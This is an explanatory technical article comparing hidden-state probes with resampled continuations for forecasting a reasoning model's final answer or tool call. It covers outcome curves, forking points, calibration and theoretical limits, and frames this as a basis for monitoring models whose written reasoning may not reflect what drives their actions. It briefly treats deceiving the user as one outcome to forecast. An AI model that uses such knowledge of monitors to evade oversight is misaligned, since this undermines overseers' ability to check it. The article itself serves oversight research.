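# Forecasting a language model's final answer or action from its activations and from resampled continuations

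## Sampled reasoning, hidden states and two ways to forecast the ending

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many current models, known as reasoning models, write out their reasoning before they answer a question or take an action such as running a web search. Researchers have two main ways to forecast how a run will end from a point partway through that reasoning. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers the model computes internally as it writes, or they can have the model continue from the same point many times and count how often each ending occurs.

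The forecasts matter for oversight because developers rely partly on a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, and that reasoning may not show what drives the model's actions. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. They mention actions and internal activations as things that monitors could also examine.

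### One token at a time

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Each draw depends on the earlier ones, so a small accident early on can change the ending. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the British head of state. The model may name Queen Elizabeth if it happens to write that the current year is 2021, but King Charles if it writes 2024.

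A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting scores to probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1 have probabilities of about 0.66 and 0.34 at temperature 0.6, and as the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the more likely token approaches 1. In practice, runs at temperature 0 can still differ. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports how many distinct sequences of actions four models produced when each ran five times at temperature 0 on each of 20 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged one sequence per question, GPT-5 averaged 1.4 and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3. Any statement about how likely an ending is therefore applies to a model with particular sampling settings.

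A trajectory is one complete run, from the prompt through the reasoning text to the final answer or action. A prefix is the prompt plus the text generated up to a given point. The outcome is the category of the final answer or action, such as A to D on a multiple-choice question, or tool call and no tool call.

A model given the same prompt repeatedly can vary in both the steps it takes and the outcome it reaches. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office-style tasks, ten times each at temperature 1.0, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. The sequences of tools used in two runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical, and 0.79 when the request was deliberately vague. Runs can take different routes to the same ending, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures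 the consistency of outcomes and trajectories separately. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an agent built on GPT-5 that solved about 78% of its tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36% in all ten. The agent therefore sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on roughly four tasks in ten, though changes in the computer environment may account for some of that.

When a model acts without reasoning first, the probability of an outcome can be easy to find. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. Tool calls then start with a special marker token, so the probability of a tool call is the probability that the marker is the first token. Over 200 coding tasks, it averaged about 0.85 for neutral requests and 0.004 for requests with a verb such as "discuss". When the model reasons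 first, the probability of a tool call is instead a sum over every text the model might write before it, each weighted by its own probability. Researchers can't compute this sum directly, but they can estimate the outcome probability at a given prefix by resampling, which means generating many continuations from that prefix and counting how many end in each outcome.

### Hidden states and probes

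A language model computes next-token probabilities by passing text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a vector of typically thousands of numbers. Each layer updates a token's hidden state using information from only that token and earlier ones. Researchers can therefore run a finished trajectory through the model once and read the hidden states at any point, unaffected by the text that follows. The pre-reasoning state is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning text exists.

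A linear probe works on one hidden state h. It multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability: p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained such probes to forecast tool calls. They had Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B reason through requests from two benchmarks, and labelled each trajectory 1 if it ended in a tool call and 0 otherwise. They saved the hidden states at nine positions, from just before the reasoning to the first token after it, and fitted a separate probe for every combination of layer and position. They adjusted each probe's weights to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(the probability the probe gave to the outcome that occurred) and penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

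The probe must then be tested on trajectories it was not trained on. If a problem has several trajectories, all of them should go in either the training set or the test set, as Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) did in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. Otherwise, a probe could score well by recognising a problem and predicting its usual ending.

An attention probe uses the hidden states of all the tokens in a prefix. In its simplest form, it computes a score q·h from each token's hidden state h, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of a second quantity, v·h. Training sets both q, which determines how much each token counts, and v, which determines what the probe extracts from it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version, with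 several such pairs and a small neural network in front. According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the reason for pooling across tokens is that a single hidden state contains information from earlier tokens only in compressed and filtered form.

Pooling can make a large difference. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an attention probe on random prefixes of trajectories by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with public weights, to predict the letter the model would finally choose on four-option exam questions. Averaged over positions, the probe was right 88% of the time, compared with 32% for a linear probe and 28%, about chance, for an attention probe trained on random labels. Boppana and colleagues take the random-label result as a sign that the first probe reads out information rather than working out the answer itself. That seems too strong,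 because nothing learned from random labels would carry over to new questions, so the control would have scored near chance whether or not the first probe was working out the answer.

### Scoring a forecast

Accuracy is the share of trajectories whose outcome a probe predicts correctly. It misleads when one outcome dominates. If 70% of trajectories end without a tool call, a rule that always predicts "no call" is right 70% of the time. Many papers therefore report the AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive case (say, a trajectory that ended in a tool call) a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so halving every score would not change it.

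When a probe is compared with resampling, the values of its forecasts matter too. A probe is calibrated if its forecasts match the observed rates across the whole scale, so that about 30% of the cases given 0.3 turn out positive. The expected calibration error groups the forecasts into bins and averages the gap between the forecast and the observed rate. If 30% of trajectories end in a tool call, forecasting 0.3 for every one gives no calibration error but doesn't distinguish one trajectory from another. The Brier score penalizes both poor calibration and failure to distinguish trajectories. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.16 has a squared error of about 0.03 if no tool call follows and 0.71 if one does.

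A probe can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether an intermediate answer in a model's reasoning was correct, which is a slightly different label from the outcome. For one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on logic questions ranked answers to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, about as well as a probe trained on AIME itself, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.80. But its calibration error was 0.31, against 0.10 for the AIME-trained probe, so its outputs were far off when read as probabilities.

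A score also needs a baseline for comparison. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a mathematics trajectory would end in a correct answer. They compared it with a text baseline, a predictor that uses none of the model's hidden states. Theirs used eleven features of the written text, such as how often the model backtracked. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 on both a 4-billion- and an 8-billion-parameter model, and the text baseline reached 0.78 and 0.77, respectively. The text features alone were therefore enough to get most of the probe's advantage over chance.

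### One request, cut at three points

Suppose a user types "play Baby Shark" to a model whose only tool, set_volume, changes the playback volume. The request comes from an example in Esakkiraja and colleagues, in which the probe put the probability of a tool call at 0.16 and Qwen3-4B then replied that it could not play the song. Suppose also that on repeated runs the model sometimes declines and sometimes calls set_volume anyway. The table follows one trajectory that ends with the model declining. Apart from the 0.16, the table's text and numbers are invented for illustration.

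| Cut | Reasoning written since the previous cut | Probe: probability of a tool call | Resampling: tool calls in 100 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, only the prompt | 0.16 | 30 |
| 2 | "They want a song. All I have is a volume control. Maybe turning it up is what they mean." | 0.25 | 60 |
| 3 | "No, that wouldn't start any music. I'll explain that I can't play it." | 0.03 | 1 |

The resampled numbers estimate how often this model reaches each ending from this prefix under these settings, with some sampling error (about five percentage points at cuts 1 and 2). They form the outcome curve when plotted against position. At cut 2 most continuations end in a tool call, yet the trajectory itself went on to decline, which can happen because it is just one more draw. The probe computes its numbers from the hidden states at this point, using weights fitted to the endings of other trajectories.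 Calibration is an average over many cases, so a probe can be well calibrated across thousands of requests and still be 14 points off on this one.

The two methods also differ in what they require. A probe needs the hidden states, and so it needs access to the model's weights. Given that access it costs next to nothing, because the model computes its hidden states anyway; Google already uses probes in Gemini to detect misuse, as Kramár and colleagues report. Resampling works without the weights, and Bigelow and colleagues applied it to GPT-3.5, a closed model. It does need a real prefix to continue from. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models give outside users only summaries of their reasoning, while Anthropic has a mode that returns the raw text. Someone who holds only a summary cannot restart the model from the middle of its reasoning. And resampling is expensive: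 the small table above already takes 300 continuations for a single trajectory. Boppana and colleagues consider thorough resampling prohibitively costly for very large models or very long reasoning. (A cheaper option is to cut the reasoning off and make the model answer at once, which gives a forced answer.)

At cut 2, the probe gives 0.25 and resampling gives 0.60. If an overseer wants to know how often the model would call the tool from here, resampling measures that directly and the probe is wrong. The reason for the error is less clear. The hidden states might contain the better figure and the probe might have failed to extract it, or the probe might rely on a feature that usually accompanies declining but does not here. At cut 3, both methods put the probability of a tool call close to zero, but this may not mean that the model has decided against it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not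 a Decision* (2026) notes that researchers commonly take a successful answer probe as evidence of a decision. It disputes this inference because, just before a model writes down a candidate answer, its hidden state must contain the information needed to write it, whether or not the model will end up choosing that answer.

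## What resampling measures: the outcome curve

The outcome probability that resampling estimates can be written as a sum. A continuation's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the outcome probability of A adds these up:

P(A | prefix) = Σ P(continuation | prefix), summed over every continuation that ends in A

The outcome curve has one line per outcome, and the lines add up to one at every position. The outcome is usually an exam answer, but it can also be a behaviour, such as whether the final answer deceives the user. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition and argues for keeping all the lines. Entropy, a common summary, measures how widely the probability is spread over answers. If a model goes from 90% on one answer to 90% on another, the entropy is the same at the start and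 the end, so it doesn't show the reversal.

### Forking Paths Analysis, step by step

Bigelow and colleagues ran their version of this measurement, Forking Paths Analysis, on GPT-3.5. They began with a base path, a single response to a question in which the model took the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding). At each position t, they selected up to ten possible tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%. For each token w, they gave the model the question and the base path before t, followed by w, and had it write 30 continuations. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, extracted the final answer from each continuation, and a short program reduced it to a category.

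The outcome distribution at position t is an average over the tokens, weighted by how likely the model was to write each one:

o_t(A) = Σ_w p(w | prefix) × (share of the continuations after w that end in A)

Tokens below 5% probability drop out, so the remaining weights need rescaling to add up to one. Bigelow and colleagues also describe weighting each continuation by its own probability. A plain count already accounts for this probability because the model generates likely continuations more often, so weighting them again would give likely continuations too much weight.

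One of their physics questions shows how a fork arises. When stating an acceleration, the model had a 54% chance of writing 9, for 9.8 m/s², and a 29% chance of writing 8, for 8.9, the result of the equation in the previous sentence. Suppose that every continuation after 9 ended in the answer 9.8 and every continuation after 8 ended in 8.9. Ignoring other tokens, the outcome probability of 9.8 would be 0.54/0.83, or 0.65, before this token and 1 after it. The measured curve behaved much like this. The outcome stayed uncertain for most of the response, and the distribution collapsed onto one answer when the model wrote 9.8. On a question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" and the distribution collapsed onto Mia Sara.

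To find forks automatically, Bigelow and colleagues reduced each curve to a single line showing the distance between the distribution at position t and the one at the start. They fitted straight segments to this line with a statistical model that estimates the number and positions of the breaks between segments. They counted a response as forked if having at least one break was more than nine times as probable as having none. With 30 questions per task, the share of forked responses was 0% for a simple puzzle about flipping coins, 7% for short stories, 43% for MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and 63% for a task of joining the last letters of names. A token's probability had almost no correlation with the probability of a break there. In one arithmetic problem, both forks were at opening brackets.

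The method can miss a switch between two answers if the switch leaves the distance from the starting distribution unchanged. Tokens that the base path did not take also have little effect on o_t if they were unlikely. A token with a 6% chance of appearing can shift o_t by at most about 0.06, even if it would reverse the answer. Bigelow and colleagues analysed these alternatives separately and found that the risk of sampling one that changes the answer adds up over a response. The responses with the highest risk were not the ones with the most breaks.

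### How much of a curve is sampling error

If the true probability of an outcome is p, an estimate from S continuations has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/S). The last column of the table gives the highest p that is compatible, at the 95% level, with never seeing the outcome in S continuations.

| Continuations (S) | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Standard error at p = 0.1 | Upper limit after zero occurrences |
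|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.02 | 0.015 |

Halving the error takes four times as many samples. At S = 20, the estimates at two neighbouring positions that both have a true value of 0.5 will differ by 0.3 or more about 8% of the time, so a 200-token stretch where the true value stays at 0.5 would contain around 16 such jumps. These jumps affect any statistic that counts changes. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues sampled 16 continuations every 16 tokens and counted how often the leading answer changed. When two answers are nearly tied, many of those changes will be noise. Noise must also account for some of the variation they found between individual trajectories, which was larger than the variation between models or tasks.

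Next-token probabilities can reduce the error without further sampling, because the model computes them anyway. Forking Paths Analysis already uses them to weight its branches. In the idealised physics example, where each branch always ends the same way, the weighted estimate has no sampling error. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) generalises the idea. Its method starts from a rough guess of the expected result at each prefix and, at every step, averages the guess over all possible next tokens instead of using only the one drawn. A perfect guess would remove the error, but for an outcome probability the perfect guess is the outcome curve itself. With imperfect guesses, the method cut variance by a median of 36% when estimating how often a detector would flag watermarked text, about the same reduction as drawing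 56% more samples.

### Forking Fast

Cost is the main obstacle to low-noise curves. Each base path in the GPT-3.5 study took about a million tokens, which cost about $2. If continuations are about as long as the rest of the trajectory, resampling S times at each of K evenly spaced positions in a trajectory of T tokens takes roughly S × K × T/2 tokens. Resampling at every token makes K equal to T, so the number of tokens generated grows with the square of the trajectory's length. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) resampled at every sentence of trajectories from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, which averaged 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences. At 100 continuations per position, a trajectory of that length would need about 30 million tokens if resampled at every sentence and 885 million if resampled at every token.

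*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) looked for ways to reduce the amount of resampling needed. An AI agent called Silico did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. The study used the 100 exam questions of tinyMMLU and two models with 8 billion parameters each. It resampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, at every sentence. It generated 200 continuations for each plausible next token, for a total of 1.77 billion tokens.

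For two questions, the study drew 1,000 continuations per branch, split them into separate groups and compared the groups' estimates. The gaps shrank with the square root of the group size and were within 2% of what independent (multinomial) draws would give. This is mainly a check on the software, because continuations from the same prefix are independent draws by construction. With most of the noise gone, the curves were flat or drifted slowly over long stretches and changed sharply only at a few forking points. Much of the jitter in curves from smaller samples is therefore sampling error, and most individual words have little effect on the ending.

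If a curve is flat between forks, neighbouring positions measure nearly the same probability, so pooling their samples makes sense. The smoothing method in *Forking Fast* first searches for change points and cuts the curve there. Within each segment, it averages the answer counts of nearby positions, giving closer ones more weight. *Forking Fast* tunes the method's settings by holding out part of the sample and testing how well the rest predicts it. For Llama, smoothing five continuations per branch at every token was as accurate overall as using 22 times as many without smoothing. The multiplier fell to 7.3 at 30 continuations and 1.6 at 100. For the reasoning model, whose text was split into sentences, it was 4.9 at five continuations and 3.1 at 30.

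Smoothing stops helping at the largest forks. The study measured a fork's size as the amount of probability that moves between outcomes from one position to the next. Within ten tokens of a fork, smoothing improved the estimates when the cutoff for a fork was 0.10. It made no difference at a cutoff of 0.15, and at 0.20, which 21 questions reached, it was slightly worse than the raw data. This is probably because a slightly misplaced break makes the method average values from both sides of the jump. Spacing the cuts widely did more harm. With 30 continuations, the error near forks rose from 0.07 when cutting every four tokens to 0.16 when cutting every 16, where the method effectively missed the fork. The method's 90% uncertainty intervals also contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time on the questions used to develop it. Smoothing can map the flat stretches with fewer samples,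 but studying a fork closely still requires many raw samples at every token around it.

### Choices that change the curve

Two researchers can resample the same model on the same question and get different curves, partly because they may use different base paths. In the physics example, a greedy path always writes 9, so the curve for 9.8 jumps from 0.65 to 1. A sampled path would write 8 about a third of the time, and the curve would then fall to 0. Over many sampled paths the rises and falls cancel out, because the outcome probability at a prefix is the average of its values one token later, weighted by the probability of each token. They need not cancel along a greedy path, so a steady climb there may not be typical of the model's runs.

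The sampling settings change the outcome probabilities themselves. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues compared settings across sixteen models and found that a higher temperature spread the probability over more answers. It also delayed commitment, which they defined as the point after which one answer's probability stays at 80% or above. Many studies use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step. Any ending that depends on one of those tokens gets an outcome probability of zero, even if the model would sometimes reach it without top-p sampling.

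A limit on the length of continuations can create a false fork in the outcome curve. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut the trajectories of two small models on 89 mathematics problems and allowed each continuation 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Some curves jumped from failure to success partway through, which looked like a breakthrough. When Bulut raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from the first 16 tokens of the trajectory. The jump had occurred where the remaining reasoning became short enough to fit within the original limit.

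Bulut then compared prefixes with fresh attempts of the same total length. Only one of the 178 pairs of problem and model had a prefix that did much better than fresh attempts on a problem that a 4,096-token fresh attempt did not reliably solve. This understates how common breakthroughs are, since 84 pairs never reached the required success rate and 43 reached it within 16 tokens. Excluding those pairs gives a fairer rate of one in 51, which is still low. The estimates were also noisy, because with four continuations, a true success rate of 0.5 yields three or more successes 31% of the time.

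The outcome curve also depends on how answers are extracted. In one example from *Forking Fast*, the fork is the point where the reasoning model's continuations stop arriving at any answer, so the probability moves to the category "Other". On open-ended questions, Bigelow and colleagues found that their program sometimes treated nearly identical answers as competing outcomes because they were worded differently.

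Resampling at each sentence instead of each token saves money but locates a change less precisely. It also makes it harder to tell whether a sentence mattered, because the model often replaces it with another that means the same thing. Bogdan and colleagues therefore compared the original only with replacements that differed in meaning. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that even then the original idea may reappear later in the text, so resampling at one position can understate the sentence's influence.

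### The chance of success from a partial solution

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues at Apple (2026) plotted the probability that a continuation reaches the correct answer, which they call the potential. They estimated it from 128 continuations and subtracted the prefix's length from the length limit, so the total length allowed was the same for every prefix. Their main results come from six models on the 2024 AIME mathematics problems. They kept only trajectories that ended correctly, on problems the model sometimes got wrong, and divided each trajectory into 20 chunks. The table gives the share of trajectories with each feature.

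| Feature | Definition | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Insight | Rises by at least 40 points in one step, not counting the last two | 36–62% |
| Tangent | Falls by at least 30 points, over any number of steps | 5–41% |
| Late spike | Still below 5% at the second-to-last step | 0–20% |
| Monotone | Never falls by more than 10 points in one step | 15–45% |

In one trajectory, Qwen2.5-7B had to optimise the dimensions of a box. The potential dropped sharply when the model tried an inequality with too loose a bound. It recovered when the model identified that two sides must be equal, and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. The last jump came from simple arithmetic, although the model had just done harder arithmetic reliably. Late spikes in potential were mostly lucky guesses. For example, Qwen3-0.6B reasoned at length without raising its chances, then gave the correct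 answer, 80, while stating in its output that its reasoning did not support it.

The insights and tangents are too large to be sampling error, but the figures for monotone curves are less reliable. If a curve's true value stayed at exactly 0.5, estimates from 128 continuations would still show at least one drop of more than 10 points in over half of cases. Some of the trajectories that failed the test for monotone curves may therefore have had no real drop.

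Bachmann and colleagues also prove that, among trajectories that end correctly, the average potential never falls from one token to the next. They interpret this as reasoning accumulating evidence for the answer, but it follows from selecting trajectories by how they end. Over all sampled trajectories, the average potential stays level. The proof works for any outcome, so among trajectories that end in a particular wrong answer, the average probability of that answer never falls either.

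The potential only distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, so it can stay near zero while the model switches between wrong answers. Bachmann and colleagues therefore also plotted the probability of the trajectory's final answer, right or wrong. By this measure, correct answers were not always more stable than wrong ones, and some models settled on a wrong answer very early.

### What a flat curve establishes

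A curve that stays near 0 or 1 shows that continuations from those prefixes rarely end differently under that sampling setup. The number of samples limits how precisely we can estimate how rarely. If all 30 continuations from one position end in "No", the true probability of "No" could still be as low as about 0.9. A long flat stretch is stronger evidence because each position adds more continuations.

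An outcome curve can be flat even if the model has no answer at the start and works it out in the text, as long as it almost always gets it right. In the coin task, GPT-3.5 read that a coin is heads up, that one person turns it over and that another does not, and had to say whether it was still heads up. The curves were mostly flat from the first token, and Bigelow and colleagues concluded that the model "decides" on its final response at the beginning. But the curves are also consistent with the model reliably working out the answer as it writes. Bachmann and colleagues make a similar point about long multiplication. If a model multiplies reliably, the potential stays level throughout the calculation, even though the model could not give the answer without doing it.

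Resampling cannot separate these cases, because every continuation includes the rest of the reasoning. Forced answers leave it out, and Bogdan and colleagues found that the two methods identify different sentences as important. Calculations changed the forced answers most, while plans and expressions of doubt, including backtracking, changed the resampled answers most. One would expect this if many calculations are necessary for the answer but bound to happen once the model has written a plan.

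## What an ideal probe could know

A probe forecasts the outcome from the hidden states at the prefix alone, without generating continuations. Probability theory limits how well any probe can do this, whatever the model, because models generate text by sampling.

Let V be the probability of a given outcome at a prefix. Let Y be 1 if a single run from that prefix ends in that outcome and 0 otherwise, and let g be the probe's forecast. Resampling estimates V directly. A probe usually learns from Y, with only one result per trajectory.

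### What training aims at

Suppose many training prefixes produce the same hidden states, and 60% of their trajectories end in a tool call. The probe must give all of them the same forecast g. Its average cross-entropy is −0.6 log g − 0.4 log(1 − g), which is lowest at g = 0.6. Squared error is also lowest there. A loss that rewards the true rate in this way is called proper. The same argument applies to every possible value h of the hidden states, so the ideal probe gives

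g*(h) = E[Y | h] = E[V | h]

Subhnil and colleagues prove this as the first of two propositions. The second equality holds because the model computes the hidden states h from the prefix by a fixed procedure, so h contains nothing about the outcome that the prefix lacks. The ideal forecast is therefore the average outcome probability over all prefixes that share the same h. If two equally common prefixes share h and have outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the ideal forecast is 0.6 for both. This forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it differs from each prefix's outcome probability by 30 percentage points. If the second prefix is three times as common as the first, the forecast drops to 0.45.

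The forecast equals V only if the hidden states retain everything in the prefix that is relevant to the outcome. Subhnil and colleagues call this condition "representation sufficiency" but did not test it.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a standard transformer with random initial weights, trained by gradient descent, almost surely gives different prompts different hidden states at the last token. In billions of comparisons on six models, no two prompts had the same state. The proof treats hidden states as exact numbers, and rounding them can break the guarantee. Where the guarantee holds, the last hidden state identifies the whole prefix and therefore determines V.

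But to use that fact, a probe might have to reconstruct the text from the hidden state and then work out how the model would continue it, and a linear probe can do neither. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that the reconstruction problem has a single correct answer, but that computing it efficiently is difficult. A gap between a real probe and V is therefore more likely to come from limits on what the probe can extract than from the model having discarded information.

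The result also means that an unrestricted probe could match V even if the model doesn't represent V anywhere. Anyone with the prefix and the model's weights can compute the same hidden states, so in principle the probe has no extra information.

### The Brier score and its floor

The Brier score shows how far a forecast is from V. To see this, write the error Y − g as (Y − V) + (V − g) and square it. The cross term averages zero, because Y averages V at each prefix and the prefix alone determines g. That leaves

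E[(Y − g)²] = E[V(1 − V)] + E[(V − g)²]

The term V(1 − V) comes from the randomness of sampling, which no forecast can reduce. The other term is the squared distance between the probe's output and V, which is zero only when the probe outputs V. So, on average, no probe can forecast a run sampled under the same settings better than V, the true outcome probability. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves the same identity for the probability that a model answers a question correctly.

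The table applies it to three equally common prefixes and an invented probe.

| V | Forecast g | Floor V(1 − V) | Probe's error (V − g)² | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Average | | 0.167 | 0.017 | 0.183 |

The probe gets its worst score at the prefix where its forecast is exactly right. Sampling randomness accounts for over 90% of its average score. A rule that always forecasts the overall rate, 0.53, would score 0.249, so the probe closes about four fifths of the gap between that rule and the lowest average score that sampling randomness allows.

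*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) divides the probe's error further, into miscalibration and information lost when the probe reduces its input to one score. The constant forecast of 0.53 is perfectly calibrated, so its entire error (0.082) comes from giving different prefixes the same score. The probe in the table gives each prefix its own score, so its error is all miscalibration, and replacing 0.8 with 0.9 and 0.4 with 0.2 would remove it. Such recalibration takes little compute, but it can't separate prefixes that a probe scores the same.

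### Correcting for a finite number of continuations

Researchers don't know V, so they compare the probe with an estimate V̂ from S continuations. The estimate has its own error, which makes the gap look larger than it is:

E[(V̂ − g)²] = (V − g)² + V(1 − V)/S

With one continuation per prefix, this is the Brier decomposition again. With 20 continuations, the sampling term averages 0.008 over the three prefixes, which would raise the measured squared gap from its true value of 0.017 to 0.025. Even an ideal probe would seem to miss by about nine percentage points, the square root of 0.008.

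Subtracting V̂(1 − V̂)/(S − 1) from each squared gap and then averaging over prefixes removes the inflation. The divisor is S − 1 because V̂(1 − V̂) is, on average, (S − 1)/S times V(1 − V). The correction needs at least two continuations per prefix. It can make individual squared gaps negative, so only the average is meaningful. In the Baby Shark example, the probe gave 0.25 at cut 2, and 60 of 100 continuations ended in a tool call. The squared gap is 0.1225 and the correction is 0.0024, so sampling error explains almost none of that disagreement.

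The same arithmetic can be used to compare the probe with resampling. When V̂ is used to forecast a fresh run, its expected error is V(1 − V)/S above the floor. The probe in the table has an average error of 0.017, which equals the average V(1 − V) of 0.167 divided by 10. No probe can forecast better than the true outcome probability, but this one forecasts a new run as well as ten continuations per prefix would, and better than five.

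Other statistics also need correcting. Entropy computed from a sample is too low on average, a bias that *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) acknowledges in its estimates from 16 continuations. With two equally likely answers, an estimate from that many continuations falls about 0.03 below the true value of 0.69 on average. Sampling error also limits rank correlations. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes on hidden states from before the answer could rank questions by a model's success rate. For GPT-OSS-20B, they estimated each rate from five attempts, so the estimate could take only six values. Even a probe that output every true success rate would not have matched the estimated ranking perfectly.

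### One prompt, many endings

Before the model starts reasoning, every run of a prompt has the same prefix and therefore the same activations. The sampling software generates the random numbers that pick the tokens, so the activations contain no information about them. If 60% of runs end in a tool call, an ideal probe outputs 0.6 for every run. Runs that call the tool get the same score as runs that don't, so the probe's AUROC within that prompt is exactly 0.5.

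Any success of a pre-reasoning probe on sampled runs must therefore come from differences between prompts. The probe can learn that some requests nearly always lead to a tool call and others almost never do, but when a prompt can lead to either outcome, it can't predict which one a particular run will reach.

When outcomes are random, there is a ceiling on the AUROC of even an ideal probe, which outputs each prompt's exact outcome probability. Suppose that probability is 0.9 for half the prompts and 0.1 for the other half. A random positive case comes from the 0.9 group 90% of the time, and a random negative case comes from the 0.1 group 90% of the time. The probe therefore ranks 81% of positive-negative pairs correctly and 1% incorrectly. In the other 18%, both cases come from the same group and tie, which counts as half correct. The AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

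Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, give the general formula. If V and V′ are the outcome probabilities of two prompts drawn at random, and θ is the overall share of positive cases, then

best AUROC = E[max{V(1 − V′), V′(1 − V)}] / (2θ(1 − θ))

If half the prompts lead to the outcome with probability v and the other half with probability 1 − v, where v is above one half, the ceiling on the probe's score is v. A score of 0.95 would therefore rule out a mixture of 0.9 and 0.1, apart from chance variation in the test set. Higher scores require prompts that come closer to determining the outcome.

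However, a high AUROC can hide a minority of prompts whose outcome is undecided. Suppose 45% of prompts always lead to a tool call, 45% never do and 10% do half the time. Only pairs in which both cases come from the last group are hard to rank, and these make up 1% of pairs, so the ceiling is 0.995. Computing the ceiling also takes many continuations per prompt. With a single continuation, every estimate of V is 0 or 1, and the formula gives a ceiling of 1 regardless of the true values.

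The ceiling changes if the label isn't the outcome of one sampled run. Under greedy decoding, each prompt has one ending, so V is 0 or 1 and the ceiling is 1. If the label is the majority outcome of five runs, the ceiling is also close to 1 for clear-cut prompts. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, it rises to 0.99.

Lugoloobi and colleagues compared these two kinds of label on mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, their linear probe had an AUROC of 0.84 when predicting whether the greedy answer was correct and 0.76 when predicting whether the majority answer from five samples was correct. They suggest that greedy decoding makes the label less noisy, but the results for their other two models don't support this. The AUROC was 0.79 for greedy and 0.80 for majority on the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 0.68 for greedy and 0.85 for majority on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B. Removing noise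 from the label raises the highest AUROC a probe could reach, but it doesn't ensure that a trained probe gets closer to that limit.

### Why the ideal forecast improves as the text grows

The outcome curve of a sampled trajectory is a martingale, because each outcome probability is the average of its possible values one token later. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) compares a martingale to a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal their current holdings. Whatever the curve's history, its expected change at the next token is zero, even if it has been climbing for 500 tokens.

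The remaining uncertainty, V(1 − V), falls on average as the model writes. If V is 0.5 and the next sentence will move it to either 0.9 or 0.1, its expected value stays at 0.5, but V(1 − V) falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Each move reduces V(1 − V), on average, by the expected square of the move. Since V ends at 0 or 1, where V(1 − V) is 0, the squared moves over a whole trajectory add up, on average, to the starting value of V(1 − V).

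This limits how often a model can change course. Of the trajectories whose curves for an outcome ever fall to 0.5 or below, at least half end in a different outcome. If the outcome's probability at the prompt is 0.9, only 10% of all trajectories end differently, so at most 20% can ever fall that far. If measured curves show many more reversals than this, either sampling error is creating them or the curves do not come from ordinary sampled trajectories.

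The ideal forecast also improves on average as the text grows, whether measured by Brier score, accuracy or AUROC, because a longer prefix contains everything in the shorter one. The outcome of a single trajectory can still become harder to predict, for example when V drops from 0.9 to 0.5.

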